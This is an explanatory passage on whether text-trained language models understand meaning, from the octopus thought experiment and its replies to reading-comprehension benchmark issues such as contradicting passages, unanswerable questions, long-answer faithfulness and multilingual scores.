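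"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. The paper illustrates this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies and takes one speaker's place. It manages small talk well, but when the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts and asks for suggestions, it can only repeat the kind of praise it has seen before. When she faces a bear and has only a few sticks, the octopus cannot help her make a weapon, because it does not know what the words refer to.

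Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only on predicting text. They exempt systems trained on reading comprehension questions, because those questions provide information about how pieces of text are related in meaning. They also accept that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs. Their argument therefore does not cover BERT after its training on SQuAD, and it applies only partly to models that can process exam pages as images.

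*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that a concept's meaning comes mostly from its relations to other concepts and does not depend on a link to objects. A postage stamp, for example, could be made of glass or be too small to see. Its role makes it a stamp: people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Text contains traces of such relations because people used the concepts when they wrote it.

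As evidence, they cite a study in which a model trained only on text related colour words to one another much as the colours themselves are related. They do not claim that such models have the whole of human meaning. They say the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, much as people who have never heard of H₂O lack part of the concept of water. Their argument depends on a disputed theory of concepts, but under that theory researchers can at least investigate the question by examining how a model's internal states relate to one another.

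*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises another reply, from Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having had contact with it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. A model trained on that community's writing might refer to it in the same way.

In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51% of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question was about what some future model might do, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought of the models of the time.

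Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether it would still make sense to speak of shortcuts if a model's statistical patterns gave it abilities equivalent to human understanding. A practical answer for reading tests is that a pattern is a shortcut if it stops working when someone changes the wording or the facts, as happened in the contrast sets for DROP. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) takes a similarly practical approach and defines understanding by a set of questions, answers and explanations that researchers choose. If a system kept giving good answers and explanations after every change to the wording or facts, the two sides could still disagree about whether it understood, but the disagreement would matter less to people who relied on its answers.

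### When the text contradicts what the model knows

Most passages agree with what a language model learned in training, so it may answer correctly without using the passage. The clearest test is to change a fact in the passage. If the passage says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a system that answers "Paris" when asked where the passage places the tower has not followed the text.

Novels provide some indirect evidence. In 2024, the commercial models tested in NoCha did much worse on fantasy and other speculative fiction than on historical fiction. The near-perfect results from 2026 on questions about a single chapter suggest that newer models follow invented events much better. However, models handle an unfamiliar event more easily than one that contradicts something repeated thousands of times in their training data.

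### Saying that there is no answer

Questions on RACE, the SAT and most other exams always have an answer, and the scoring rewards guessing. Suppose a system assigns a 30% probability to its best answer and a 50% probability to the text containing no answer. It should answer on the first version of SQuAD, where declining always scores zero, but decline on SQuAD 2.0, where declining is right half the time.

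Systems trained for SQuAD 2.0 learned to recognise unanswerable questions well and had passed the human score by 2019. The skill did not automatically carry over to general models. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 20% lower on SQuAD 2.0 than the best specialised systems, according to research cited by Declerck and colleagues. That result is too old to describe current models, and the specialised systems had an advantage because they were trained on thousands of unanswerable questions by the same workers who wrote the test questions.

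### Staying faithful in a long answer

A system can make only one error on a test question answered with a phrase or a letter, but it can make many in a long answer. If each statement in an answer has a 99% chance of being faithful to the text, and the errors are independent, an answer with 50 statements has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of being free of errors.

The closest recent results come from *RPC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models answer questions about research papers. GPT-5 scored 68.2% on a measure similar to F1 and 54.9% for conciseness. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.2 declined overall, while Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 improved on the first measure but were less concise than earlier models. These scores are far below those on multiple-choice tests, but they don't measure faithfulness alone, since an answer can also lose marks for what it leaves out.

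### Reading in other languages

Nearly all the tests with the highest scores are in English, Chinese or Japanese. In 2023, systems had overtaken people on the main English benchmarks but still trailed them by eight points on XTREME, a collection of tasks in languages from 12 families, according to Declerck and colleagues.

The gap has probably narrowed a great deal since then. On the PISA reading questions that Sapenov and Savelka tested in 43 languages, GPT-5.1 averaged 95.0% and Claude 4.5 averaged 98.0%. These averages could include poor results in a few languages. If all the errors had been in five of the 43, GPT-5.1 would have scored about 57% there and Claude about 83%. PISA's translations also cover only languages that schools teach in, which leaves out most of the world's languages.
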